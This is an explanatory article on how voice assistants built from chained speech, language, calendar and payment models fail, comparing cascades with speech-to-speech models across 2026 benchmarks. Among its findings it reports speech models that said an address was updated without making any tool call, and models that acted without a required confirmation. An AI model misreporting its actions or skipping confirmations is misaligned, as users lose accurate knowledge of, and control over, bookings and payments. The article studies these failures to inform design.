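# AI personal assistants assembled from separate speech, language, calendar and payment models: how they fail and what oversight they need

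## What the assistant is made of

A voice assistant is software that takes a spoken request and acts on it, for instance by setting a timer, moving a meeting or booking a restaurant. It has one name and one voice, so it's easy to think of it as one program. Many assistants are really chains of separate programs, often from different companies. One program turns speech into text. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes the text and works out what to do. Other programs change the calendar or pay a deposit, and the last one reads the answer aloud. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. (The main alternative is a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio with no separate transcript in between.)

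Every part of a cascade can meet its specification and the whole chain can still book the wrong dinner. The speech recogniser outputs its best guess, but the language model receives it as plain text, which doesn't mark uncertain words. A payment program later in the chain then receives an amount with no sign that it was a guess.

### From CALO to Siri AI

People were assembling assistants from parts well before language models. In 2003 the Californian research institute SRI began work on CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, as its part of a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. SRI's history page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes a five-year, $150 million programme with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. MIT Technology Review (2007) counted 25 universities and corporations, and reported that each group worked on its own pieces of the system.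 The calendar manager was called PTIME. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent without a voice interface that does much of what people now want from a voice assistant: it handles emailed meeting requests, reserves venues, schedules events and gradually learns its user's preferences.

SRI spun the work off into a company in 2007, Apple bought the company in April 2010, and Siri launched on the iPhone 4S in October 2011 (SRI, *Siri*). Amazon followed with Alexa in November 2014, alongside the first Echo speaker (Exame, 2026). For about a decade, both products mostly matched requests against fixed lists of commands, called intents. By 2025, outside developers had written more than 80,000 "skills" to extend Alexa.

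Language models replaced the middle of this design. Amazon (2025) presented its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June 2026, two years after first promising many of its functions, and released it with its autumn software updates on 14 September.

### The dinner request

Suppose a user in London says this to an assistant:

> Book a table for four on Friday the fifteenth at seven fifteen, not at Luigi's, tell Priya, and keep the deposit under fifty pounds.

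The date is 15 January 2027, the first Friday the fifteenth after the one in May 2026. Priya keeps her calendar on Berlin time, an hour ahead of London.

This ordinary sentence can be misinterpreted in many places. "Four" sounds much like the word before it. A recogniser can spell "Priya" several ways, and the name has to match one entry in the user's contacts. Losing the "not" in "not at Luigi's" turns the only banned restaurant into the requested one. "Seven fifteen" doesn't specify morning or evening, and the intended time is 19:15 in London but 20:15 in Berlin. "Under fifty pounds" allows a £40 deposit but not a £50 one, and "fifty" is easy to confuse with "fifteen".

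The table follows the request through the chain when everything goes right. The values are illustrative and the restaurant is fictional.

| Boundary | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Microphone to endpointing | A stream of audio samples, starting at the wake phrase |
| Endpointing to speech recognition | About ten seconds of audio, with an end mark after "pounds" |
| Speech recognition to language model | "Book a table for four on Friday the 15th at 7:15, not at Luigi's, tell Priya, and keep the deposit under £50." |
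| Language model to orchestrator | `book_table`: `party_size` 4; `start` 2027-01-15 19:15; `time_zone` Europe/London; `exclude` Luigi's; `deposit_below` 50 GBP |
| Orchestrator to calendar tool, first call | Is the user free from 19:15 to 21:15, Europe/London, on 2027-01-15? |
| Orchestrator to transaction agent | Harbour Kitchen, 4 people, 2027-01-15 19:15 Europe/London, deposit below £50 |
| Transaction agent to orchestrator | Confirmed; reference HK-2093; deposit paid £40 |
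| Orchestrator to calendar tool, second call | Create "Dinner, Harbour Kitchen", 19:15 to 21:15 Europe/London; invite Priya, whose calendar displays 20:15 |
| Language model to speech synthesis | "Harbour Kitchen is booked for four on Friday the 15th of January at 7:15 in the evening. The deposit was £40, and I've sent Priya an invitation." |

### The parts in order

The chain starts with a microphone and a small program that constantly checks the sound for one phrase, such as "Hey Siri". Once the phrase matches, the device passes audio on. Software at this stage also subtracts the assistant's own voice from the recording and separates speech from background noise. Information about who spoke, and to whom, is often lost here. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats these as two distinct problems. It points out that confusing two speakers gives an irrelevant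 reply in a question-answering system, but can lead a system that acts to carry out a request on behalf of the wrong person. Even a correct match to a known voice doesn't establish that this person is allowed to spend the money.

As assistants drop the wake phrase, it gets harder for them to tell whom speech is meant for. Amazon's *Alexa+* (2026) advertises that users needn't repeat the phrase every time, so the device has to distinguish remarks meant for it from other conversation in the room. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView* gives an example from the HomeView, a home display that went on sale in November 2026, whose Siri started "talking" to the Siris on phones in the same house.

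The next step, endpointing, decides when the speaker has finished so that the next part can start. It receives the audio stream and adds little more than an end mark. The simplest version waits for a set length of silence, and newer ones also check whether the words so far form a complete thought. Both checks can fail on the dinner request. If the user pauses after "seven fifteen", the words so far make a complete and sensible request but leave out the ban on Luigi's, the message to Priya and the spending limit. For this reason Xu and colleagues separate the endpoint from what they call the commitment boundary, where a provisional interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or a request that another program can execute. A system can stop waiting for more speech without yet acting on what it has heard.

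Speech recognition, or ASR, turns the audio into text. In many systems it starts before the endpoint and revises its output as more sound arrives. More information is probably lost between speech recognition and the language model than at any other boundary. The transcript leaves out tone, hesitation and overlapping voices unless the system encodes them separately, and it usually leaves out the recogniser's uncertainty too. If the recogniser scores "fifty" at 70% and "fifteen" at 30% but passes on only the best transcript, the language model receives "£50" with no sign of the alternative. Xu and colleagues describe older dialogue systems that preserved some of this uncertainty by passing on a network of alternative words for later components to weigh.

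The language model receives the transcript along with other context, such as the current date, the device's location, earlier turns of the conversation and a list of available tools. It outputs either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a structured instruction to another program, containing a tool's name and argument values such as `4` for `party_size` or `Europe/London` for `time_zone`. The user never said "evening", "January", "2027" or "London time", so the model had to add these details to the call in the table. They are in the same format as the values the user did say, so later programs can't distinguish the two.

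A language model on its own only produces text. The orchestrator is the program that passes data between the parts, keeps track of the task's state and decides what runs next. When the model produces a tool call, the orchestrator runs the tool and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. Amazon describes building such a layer for Alexa+ because language models don't natively operate APIs, the interfaces through which one program controls another. Amazon's layer can make several calls in a row. If the booking succeeds but the invitation to Priya fails, the orchestrator has to record both outcomes, or the final reply may well mention the booking and leave out the failure.

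The calendar tool takes a start time, an end time, a time zone, a title and a guest list, and returns either a stored event or an error. It stores whatever values it receives. A call that gives 19:15 without a time zone might land in Priya's calendar as 19:15 Berlin time, an hour before the booking, and the tool would still report success. The stored event also doesn't record whether its date came from the user's words or from the model's inference.

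The transaction agent handles booking, ordering and paying. It receives a venue, a time, a party size and a means of payment, and returns a confirmation or a refusal. A typical reservation form has no field for "anywhere except Luigi's", so the orchestrator or the model has to apply that exclusion earlier, while choosing among restaurants. The deposit limit poses the same problem when a booking site accepts a card number but no maximum charge. Xu and colleagues add that a well-formed call can still lack authorisation, be rejected by the service, or run without producing the intended result.

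Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. The user can't see how the assistant spelled "Priya", or which of two Priyas it invited. A sentence such as "your table is booked" sounds equally assured whether it is based on a reference number from the restaurant or on the model's assumption that the call went through. Xu and colleagues caution that a component's report on the success of its own decision is not an independent observation of the outcome.

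### Traces and scores

To find out which part of the assistant mishandled a dinner request, an investigator needs a trace, which is a time-ordered record of what each part received, produced and did during a request. If Priya's invitation is an hour off, the trace shows whether the model left out the time zone or the calendar tool failed to apply it. Cascades are easier to trace because their intermediate outputs already exist and only need to be saved.

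Two scores describe how often the whole chain works. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that succeed on a single try, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that succeed on every one of k tries. The second score matters because language models often give different answers to the same question. Amazon acknowledges this, and calls it tolerable in some chat but not when controlling devices in a home. If an assistant has a 90% chance of getting each task right and its tries are independent, its pass@1 is 90% but its pass^8 is only about 43%. Current voice systems can have a much lower pass@1. Xu and colleagues cite 60.0% from Full-Duplex-Bench, a family of tests that includes hesitant, self-correcting speech and simulated services.

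### Who supplies the parts in late 2026

Apple controls most of the chain in Siri AI, though it describes its family of five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". One runs on Apple's more powerful devices and provides dictation and the more expressive voices. The most capable server model handles tool use and complex reasoning and runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters in June that Siri AI does not use Google's Gemini app. The Telegraph India's *Hello SirI AI* quotes him and adds that Apple refined its models using the outputs of Google's Gemini models.

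Siri AI is good at using the user's own data. It can find a confirmation number in old email, and MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* says it handles requests such as "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday". It can also act in third-party apps whose developers have added support. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, finds its models weaker than competitors' but thinks no other company can match its access to personal context and native apps. Siri AI is worse at transactions. Tom's Guide reports that it can't book an Uber, and that in a comparison of home displays Alexa+ ordered a pizza through Uber Eats while Siri only offered to make a call. On that evidence, Siri AI would probably manage the calendar entry and the message to Priya but fail to book the table, unless the user has a restaurant app that supports Siri AI.

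Google's Gemini can operate some Android apps directly. In *Google ships the AI assistant Apple promised but hasn't delivered*, Jacobs describes a beta on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones that covered a limited set of food-delivery and ride apps. In Google's recorded demonstration, Gemini took a family's food preferences from a group chat and prepared a Grubhub order, which the user reviewed and confirmed by hand. Jacobs wrote before Siri AI came out, so the list of apps may have grown since.

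Alexa+ comes closest to the dinner request. It reached the UK in March 2026 with the reservation service OpenTable as a launch partner, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (2026). Shortlist's *Amazon Alexa+ finally lands in the UK* also lists calendar entries among its functions. At the original launch, Amazon gave the example of reserving lunch and then texting a friend. Amazon says the assistant can navigate a business's website as a person would if the business has no suitable API. Its abilities differ by country. When Alexa+ arrived in Japan on 29 October 2026, Amazon still listed restaurant bookings there as a future plan.

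The assistant uses language models from two companies. Amazon's routing system sends each request to either one of its own Nova models or Anthropic's Claude. A spokesperson told NBC Miami in 2025 that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, and that the split "doesn't matter" to customers. But a trace is of limited use unless it names the model that ran, because the same sentence spoken on two different days could go to two different models.

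## Choosing between a chain of models and a single speech model

A developer building an assistant for the dinner request can choose a cascade, a speech-to-speech model or a hybrid. Even a speech-to-speech model has to write its tool calls as text, because a booking program can't accept speech. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, Google's Gemini Live and xAI's Grok Voice all do this.

In a hybrid, a speech model runs the conversation and hands harder work to a text model. The main example is GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* explains that the model passes web searches and deeper reasoning to GPT-5.5 and can keep talking while it waits. OpenAI opened GPT-Live to outside developers on 10 September, and IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* reports that they can connect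 it to GPT-6 Astra or another company's model.

| | Cascade | Speech-to-speech model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Long, because the steps run mostly in sequence | Shorter, unless the model reasons at length | Short for chat; delegated work still takes time |
| Tone and hesitation | Mostly lost in the transcript | Available to the model | Available to the speech model, but probably lost at the handover |
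| Steps open to inspection | Transcript, tool calls, reply text | Tool calls, and sometimes a transcript made alongside | Tool calls and the handover, if the developer can log it |
| Replaceable parts | Every part | Only the whole model | The text model |
| Who calls the tools | The text model | The speech model | Mainly the text model |

### Delay and tone of voice

Part of a cascade's delay comes from endpointing, which means detecting when the user has finished speaking. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that the language model can't start until the detector signals the end of speech, but signalling too early cuts the user off and signalling too late makes the assistant sluggish. GPT-Live is "full-duplex", meaning it listens and speaks at the same time, and it has no such detector in its audio path.

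*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay by playing 100 recordings of real people to six systems. Five were speech-to-speech models, and the sixth was a cascade of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, GPT-4o and an OpenAI synthesiser. The cascade took 10.12 seconds on average to deliver its answer, including 8.78 seconds before its first word. GPT-Realtime-1.5 took 6.89 seconds and Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.25. The simulated tools responded instantly, so a real restaurant booking system would add to all of these times.

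A single speech model also responds more slowly when it reasons for longer. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning effort takes 2.33 seconds to produce its first sound, compared with 1.25 seconds for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0.

A speech model receives the user's tone of voice but often doesn't act on it, which weakens the case for choosing one to preserve tone. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, asked seven systems to whisper. Gemini Live did so in 8 of 10 attempts, GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 2 each, and a chain of separate models in none. When the user whispered first, only 2 of 35 requests across all the systems got a quieter reply.

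### Accuracy and timing rarely come together

The broadest comparison of designs comes from Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*. They tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare human resources and workplace IT support, with a program playing the caller in synthetic speech. Seven systems were cascades and three were speech-to-speech models. The other two paired a language model that accepts audio with a separate synthesiser. (The researchers call those two "hybrid", but neither hands work to a text model as GPT-Live does.)

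A conversation passes on accuracy only if the agent leaves the database in exactly the right state, keeps to its instructions and the known facts, and pronounces names and numbers correctly. It passes on experience only if the agent's timing, progress and brevity are all acceptable. Each score is the share of conversations that pass.

No system scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate system, a cascade of the Nova-3 recogniser, GPT-5.4 and the Sonic 3 synthesiser, scored 0.504 on accuracy but 0.007 on experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest, with 0.47 on accuracy and 0.57 on experience. The next table lists the lowest and highest result within each design.

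| Design in Bogavelli and colleagues | Accuracy (pass@1) | Task completion | Keeping to instructions and facts | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (7 systems) | 0.21–0.50 | 0.34–0.74 | 0.27–0.75 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Audio language model plus synthesiser (2) | 0.27–0.43 | 0.47–0.67 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.02–0.42 |
| Speech-to-speech (3) | 0.16–0.47 | 0.35–0.74 | 0.13–0.36 | 0.82–0.83 |

The accuracy ranges of the two designs overlap so much that the design alone predicts little. The choice of language model seems to matter more. Two of the cascades used the same Nova-3 recogniser, but the one with GPT-5.4 scored 0.504 on accuracy and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.210. Their synthesisers also differed, though both pronounced nearly everything correctly. In a cascade, a developer can upgrade the language model without changing the recogniser.

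The designs do differ in turn-taking. The three most accurate cascades averaged more than five seconds on turns with a tool call. Bogavelli and colleagues left every system on its default turn-detection settings and skipped common tricks such as speaking a short phrase before the tool call, so a well-tuned cascade should do better. Cascades can also handle pauses badly. He and colleagues put 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of 30 sentences, and their cascade, which treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, started answering in all 30. That cascade would probably act on the dinner request before hearing about Luigi's. However, He and colleagues simulated its timing, and they point to another cascade, DuplexCascade, that handles pauses well without relying on silence.

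Evaluators flagged policy violations in a larger share of conversations with speech-to-speech models than with chains of models, a difference of 24.6 percentage points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a system that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule. Still, the violations include acting without a required confirmation, which matters a great deal in an assistant that can make payments.

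All 12 systems scored lower when they had to succeed repeatedly. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario five times and compared pass@k, the share of scenarios with at least one success in k tries, with pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k. The median gap on accuracy was 0.44. The GPT-5.4 cascade had a pass@5 of 0.809 and a pass^5 of 0.217, which means it completed about four in five scenarios at least once but had only about a one-in-five chance of completing a scenario five times in a row. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best pass^5, at 0.283. With either design, a successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the same booking will work again.

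### How far speech models trail text models

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapted 278 customer-service tasks from text to speech, using simulated callers. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text with reasoning switched on. Three speech-to-speech systems completed 31–51% with clear American speech, and 26–38% when the researchers added varied accents, background noise, lost audio and interruptions.

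| Speech-to-speech model | Release | Clean audio | Realistic audio | Effect of accents alone, retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, grok-voice-agent | December 2025 | 51% | 38% | −18 points |
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 | February 2026 | 49% | 35% | −11 points |
| Google, gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio | December 2025 | 31% | 26% | −1 point |

Much of the gap between the speech systems and GPT-5's 85% probably comes from reasoning rather than hearing. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% of tasks, only three points more than the best speech system on clean audio. Ray and colleagues didn't test a cascade, so their results can't show how much of its score GPT-5 would keep if it worked from a speech recogniser's transcripts.

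The accent results are hard to reconcile with those of Bogavelli and colleagues. In their tests, giving callers a French accent lowered task completion by 10 points on average in cascades, but no speech-to-speech model lost a significant amount of accuracy. With café noise added, the cascades lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech models stayed within 5 points of their original average. The xAI speech model in the table, however, lost 18 points to accents alone. Both teams used synthetic voices, and Bogavelli and colleagues tried only one accented voice. Robustness to accents probably depends on the particular model, so a developer has to check it with the people who will use the assistant.

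Sierra, which employs most of the benchmark's creators, reports in *τ-voice* that the best score rose from 30% for gpt-realtime-1.0 in August 2025 to 67% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got only 52.1% from the same Grok model, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, possibly because its run included accents, noise and lost audio. The newest figures are second-hand, from a retailer's blog post of August 2026. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* lists 56.5% for the new Grok model, 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 37.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

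*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) found similar results on a different set of tasks. It scored 3,825 conversations in which five commercial speech-to-speech systems handled banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest pass@1 at 0.490, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 0.433 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 0.398. The top two were about half as likely to succeed in all of three attempts as in a single attempt. GPT-Realtime-2.1 ranged from 0.200 in banking to 0.674 in travel, so an average score is a poor guide to performance on any one kind of task. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring coughs and side remarks but completed only about 1% of the tasks.

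### What speech recognition costs a cascade

In the 100 recordings from Lin and colleagues, the cascade ranked fourth of the six systems. It completed 45% of the tasks, compared with 60% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 41–54% for the other speech models. It did worst when speakers corrected themselves, completing 17.6% of those tasks, compared with 58.8% for GPT-Realtime.

In one recording, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome, then changes the destination to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. The cascade searched for flights to Rome because Whisper had finalised the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived. Gemini Live 3.1 also searched for flights to Rome, because it called the flight tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. Both systems crossed what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary too early. Only GPT-Realtime got both corrections right.

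Lin and colleagues attribute the cascade's lower score to recognition errors because, they argue, it and GPT-Realtime share an underlying language model. That inference is shaky because, even if GPT-4o and GPT-Realtime have a common origin, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and OpenAI has developed GPT-Realtime separately for live speech.

In *Audio2Tool*, Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of recognition errors more cleanly. They gave the same language model either Whisper's transcript or the exact words of the request, so any difference had to come from the transcript. Their 30,000 spoken requests are commands for cars, homes and wearable devices. The table shows how often each system both chose the right tool and got every argument value right. The last two columns compare the largest cascade and the largest speech model they tested.

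| Type of request | Qwen 8B, exact words | Qwen 8B, Whisper transcript | Gemma 27B, Whisper transcript | Qwen-3-Omni-30B, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct command | 85.6% | 78.1% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Several commands in one sentence | 38.7% | 29.4% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
| Correction mid-sentence | 46.8% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 24.8% |
| Conversation of 4–8 turns | 28.7% | 20.1% | 26.4% | 16.3% |

Speech recognition lowers Qwen 8B's score by roughly 8 to 12 points. But even when given the exact words, as a perfect recogniser would supply, the model still got more than half of the harder requests wrong.

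On requests with a correction, the speech model Qwen-3-Omni chose the right tool 81.5% of the time and the Gemma cascade 77.1%. But the speech model completed the whole call correctly only 24.8% of the time, against 44.1% for the cascade, because it was much worse at filling in the details. In the dinner request, that would mean calling `book_table` with the wrong time. Pahwa and colleagues conclude that speech models don't yet consistently outperform strong cascades. They tested only open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the leading commercial systems may not be as weak at filling in details.

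### Does a single model stop errors from spreading?

The usual argument for a speech-to-speech model is that it has no transcript, so a recognition error can't pass from one program to the next. This argument has some merit, since GPT-Realtime's handling of self-corrections and the French-accent results both suggest that it helps to have the audio available until the speaker has finished.

But a speech model can still misrecognise words. If it mistook a user's limit of fifteen pounds for fifty, it would write `deposit_below` 50 in its tool call, and the transaction agent would receive the wrong limit, just as it would from a cascade. The error would only enter the chain one step later, where nobody can see it happen.

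Mishearing of this kind is common. Bhosale and colleagues found a 17.1% error rate on credentials that callers spoke over simulated phone lines, or about one in six. The rate was 10.4% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and about twice that for its smaller version. Ray and colleagues describe speech models that got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, which blocked every later step. (Capturing names and numbers exactly is a problem for cascades too, and the next section takes it up.)

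These errors are also harder to find. In one clear, fluent recording from Lin and colleagues, the speaker asks to convert 1,000 dollars into euros. Ultravox, which processes audio without first producing a transcript, converted them into Nigerian naira. The researchers could not tell whether this was a recognition error or a reasoning error, because there was no intermediate output to check. The cascade also got the request wrong, converting dollars into dollars, but an engineer can read its Whisper transcript. If the transcript contains the word "euros", the language model made the mistake. The engineer can also correct the transcript and rerun the language model to see whether the error disappears.

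Some speech models supply transcripts, including GPT-Live-1, as IlSoftware.it notes. A transcript made alongside the reply is useful, but the model didn't necessarily act on it. The transcript could read "fifteen" while the tool call contains 50. Bogavelli and colleagues had no intermediate text to check when they graded the speech-to-speech systems, so they had to compare the replies with what the simulated caller meant to say.

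Using a single speech model doesn't guarantee that spoken replies match actions either. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 recordings from Lin and colleagues, but it had called tools in 86% of those cases. A user who hears nothing may well repeat the request and end up with two restaurant bookings. The opposite also happens. Ray and colleagues quote the reply "I've updated your shipping address" from a speech model that had made no tool call.

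A hybrid brings back an internal boundary, since the speech model has to pass the user's request to the text model. A misheard amount can cross that boundary as easily as it crosses from a recogniser to a language model. There is little evidence on whether the split helps. When He and colleagues tested GPT-Live with GPT-5.5 as its text model, it passed 34 of 50 spoken tasks, against 35 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 38 for a cascade using the small GPT-4o-mini. Those differences are too small to rank the systems. GPT-Live had the best timing score, 86%, but this fell to 56% when the researchers removed about 1.5 seconds of connection delay, because the model had often started speaking during the user's pauses. They didn't test tool calls, so it is unclear whether a hybrid would be better at booking a table.

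### Which design suits which job

A cascade suits an assistant that books and pays, especially if someone may later need to find out why it chose a particular date or amount. It also suits a developer who wants to replace one part, such as swapping in a recogniser that is more accurate with the users' accents. The best cascade and the best speech-to-speech model in Bogavelli and colleagues' study were about equally accurate, so a cascade needn't make more mistakes. Its users do have to wait a few seconds, and it needs something better than a silence timer to detect when they have finished speaking.

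A speech-to-speech model makes more sense when people interrupt and change their minds a lot, and when a wrong action is easy to undo. Setting timers, playing music and answering quick questions fit that description. If the model is also allowed to spend money, the developer should at least save the audio next to each tool call, since it may be the only reliable record of what the user asked for.

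A hybrid is attractive for long jobs, such as comparing a dozen restaurants while the user keeps adding conditions. The handover limits how easily a developer can inspect the hybrid, so the developer should check that the system can record exactly what the speech model passed on.

For the dinner request, a chain of models is the better choice on current evidence. The few seconds it adds matter less than the risk of a £40 deposit at the wrong restaurant with no transcript to help explain the mistake.

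## Hearing the request correctly

Everything a cascade does depends on its transcript. The transcript can contain misheard words, end too soon, include sentences that nobody spoke, or record a command from someone other than the user.

### How a recogniser chooses its words

The transducer, a common type of speech recogniser, cuts the audio into short frames and calculates how likely each word fragment is to come next in the text. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) uses one with 80-millisecond frames and 1,024 fragments, plus a "blank" that means there is nothing to add yet. The probabilities depend on both the sound and the text so far.

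The simplest way to turn these probabilities into a transcript is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable option at each step and never revises it. Beam search keeps several partial transcripts and ranks them by total probability, so a word that ranked second at first can still be chosen after more of the sentence is heard. That helps with "a table for four", because "a table for for" is very unlikely English. It does little for the deposit limit, since "under fifty pounds" and "under fifteen pounds" are both ordinary phrases.

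Many recognisers can also give each word a confidence score. Ideally, 70% of the words with a score of 0.7 would be right. The model's raw probability often doesn't meet this standard, because it only measures how likely the model rates one word fragment relative to the others, and a wrong fragment can get a high rating. Engineers therefore also use entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many options, or train a second model to predict errors.

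Scores used to flag speech recognition errors still miss most of them. Parashar and colleagues compared several such scores on meetings recorded with distant microphones. They set each threshold so that 70% of the flagged fragments were errors that clearer audio would fix. Entropy then caught 4% of these errors, the best existing trained estimator caught 25.3%, and their own estimator caught 32.5%.

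Most assistants pass only the top transcript to the language model. Language models take plain text, so a single transcript is easiest to send, and producing and reading several candidates adds delay. Including the confidence scores would help only a little while the scores are this unreliable.

### Why word error rate is a poor guide

Developers usually compare recognisers by word error rate, or WER:

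WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number the user said. The dinner request has 24 words, so any single error gives a WER of 1/24, or 4.2%.

| Error in the transcript | WER | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "the table" for "a table" | 4.2% | The right booking |
| "seven fifty" for "seven fifteen" | 4.2% | A table at 19:50 |
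| "at Luigi's" for "not at Luigi's" | 4.2% | A table at the one banned restaurant |
| "tell Freya" for "tell Priya" | 4.2% | An invitation to the wrong person, or to nobody |

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much the type of word matters. Their test, SpeechEvalX, has 594 spoken English requests, of which 540 need one tool call and 54 need none. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, either the exact words or a transcript from one of three recognisers. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all its values matched the reference.

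| Input to the language model | WER | Right tool, when a call was needed | Correctly made no call | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | – | 91.3% | 88.9% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 86.9% | 85.2% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer | 8.1% | 85.2% | 81.5% | 71.9% |

The model failed on 17.7% of the requests even with the exact words. Recognition errors cost it another 7.4 to 10.4 points.

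Wang and colleagues then made one small edit at a time to 210 of the requests. For example, they changed "the" to "a" in one version of "Set the temperature to 22" and "22" to "32" in another. The two versions have the same WER. The net loss in the next table is the number of calls the edit broke, minus the few it fixed, as a share of the 210.

| Type of word edited | Calls broken | Calls fixed | Net loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Net loss, Llama-3.1-8B |
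|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points | 23.3 points |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Word that determines the tool | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Other value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

An error in a negation was about nine times as damaging as one in a function word. Of the broken tool calls, 47.7% were well formed and used the right tool but contained a wrong value, which later programs are unlikely to catch.

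The recognisers' own mistakes followed a similar pattern. The call failed in 20 of the 42 cases with a mistaken negation and 35 of the 104 with a mistaken number, but in only 19 of the 201 with a mistaken function word. Many of these transcripts had several errors, so the failures can't all be attributed to a single word.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Both language models are small, the speech is largely synthetic, and a larger model might correct more errors from context. The loss from number edits is also oddly low. A changed number should nearly always produce a wrong value, yet 154 of the 210 calls kept the same score. Some of those were already wrong, but Wang and colleagues don't explain why the others' scores didn't drop.

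### Capturing exact values

A booking needs exact values, and current voice systems often fail to get even one right. *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) describes 200 tasks in which an agent phones a simulated customer to fill in a missing database field, such as a date, a name or an email address. The customer is very cooperative, spells accurately when asked and corrects mistakes. A text agent passed all 200 tasks.

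Ray and Barres tested four voice configurations, all speech-to-speech models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, and GPT-Realtime-2 at two reasoning levels. Each configuration did every task three times, once in normal conditions, once with heavy noise and lost audio, and once with interruptions and restarts. The configurations got 14–41% of the tasks right under all three conditions. Two reviewers examined 90 failed calls and blamed the agent for 81. They classed 42 of those as transcription errors and 16 as errors of logic.

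Pooled across the systems, the share of tasks passed in all three conditions varied widely by type of value: 60% for dates, 43% for times, 30% for people's names, 8% for email addresses and 2% for medications. Dates and times probably do better because they have a fixed format. In the dinner request, an assistant is therefore more likely to get "Priya" wrong than "Friday the fifteenth".

These results don't show how well a cascade would perform, since a specialised recogniser might capture names better or worse than a speech model. But the text agent's perfect score makes it unlikely that the tasks themselves caused the failures.

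### Stopping too soon

A transcript can have every word right but leave out the end of the request. This can easily happen when an assistant uses a silence timer to decide that the speaker has finished, because people often pause for longer within a turn than between turns. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 hours of conversation between pairs of people. The median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, compared with a median gap of 0.38 seconds between turns when one speaker waited for the other to finish.

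People evidently predict the end of a turn instead of waiting for silence. When turns changed smoothly, the listener typically began talking 151 milliseconds before the speaker had finished. The best of the 14 systems tested detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds.

An assistant that uses a silence timer to decide when the user has finished speaking must respond slowly to avoid most interruptions. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) calculates that, for Turkish speech, a timer has to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of mid-turn pauses. A text model that judges whether the words sound finished shortened the wait by only about 0.1 seconds.

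Text can even make endpointing worse. In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) trained endpoint detectors on English phone calls. The best one, which used sound and intonation, triggered too early on 7.8% of turns, with a median delay of 400 milliseconds. Adding the words raised early triggers to 10.7%, and a detector that used only the words triggered early on 74.8%. The typical turn lasted 10 to 11 seconds, about as long as the dinner request, and people often complete several sensible phrases in that time.

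The two results are compatible. The Turkish system consulted its text model only after the speaker went quiet, while the detector from Sharon and colleagues used the words continuously, so each complete phrase could trigger it. Text seems more useful as a second check during a silence.

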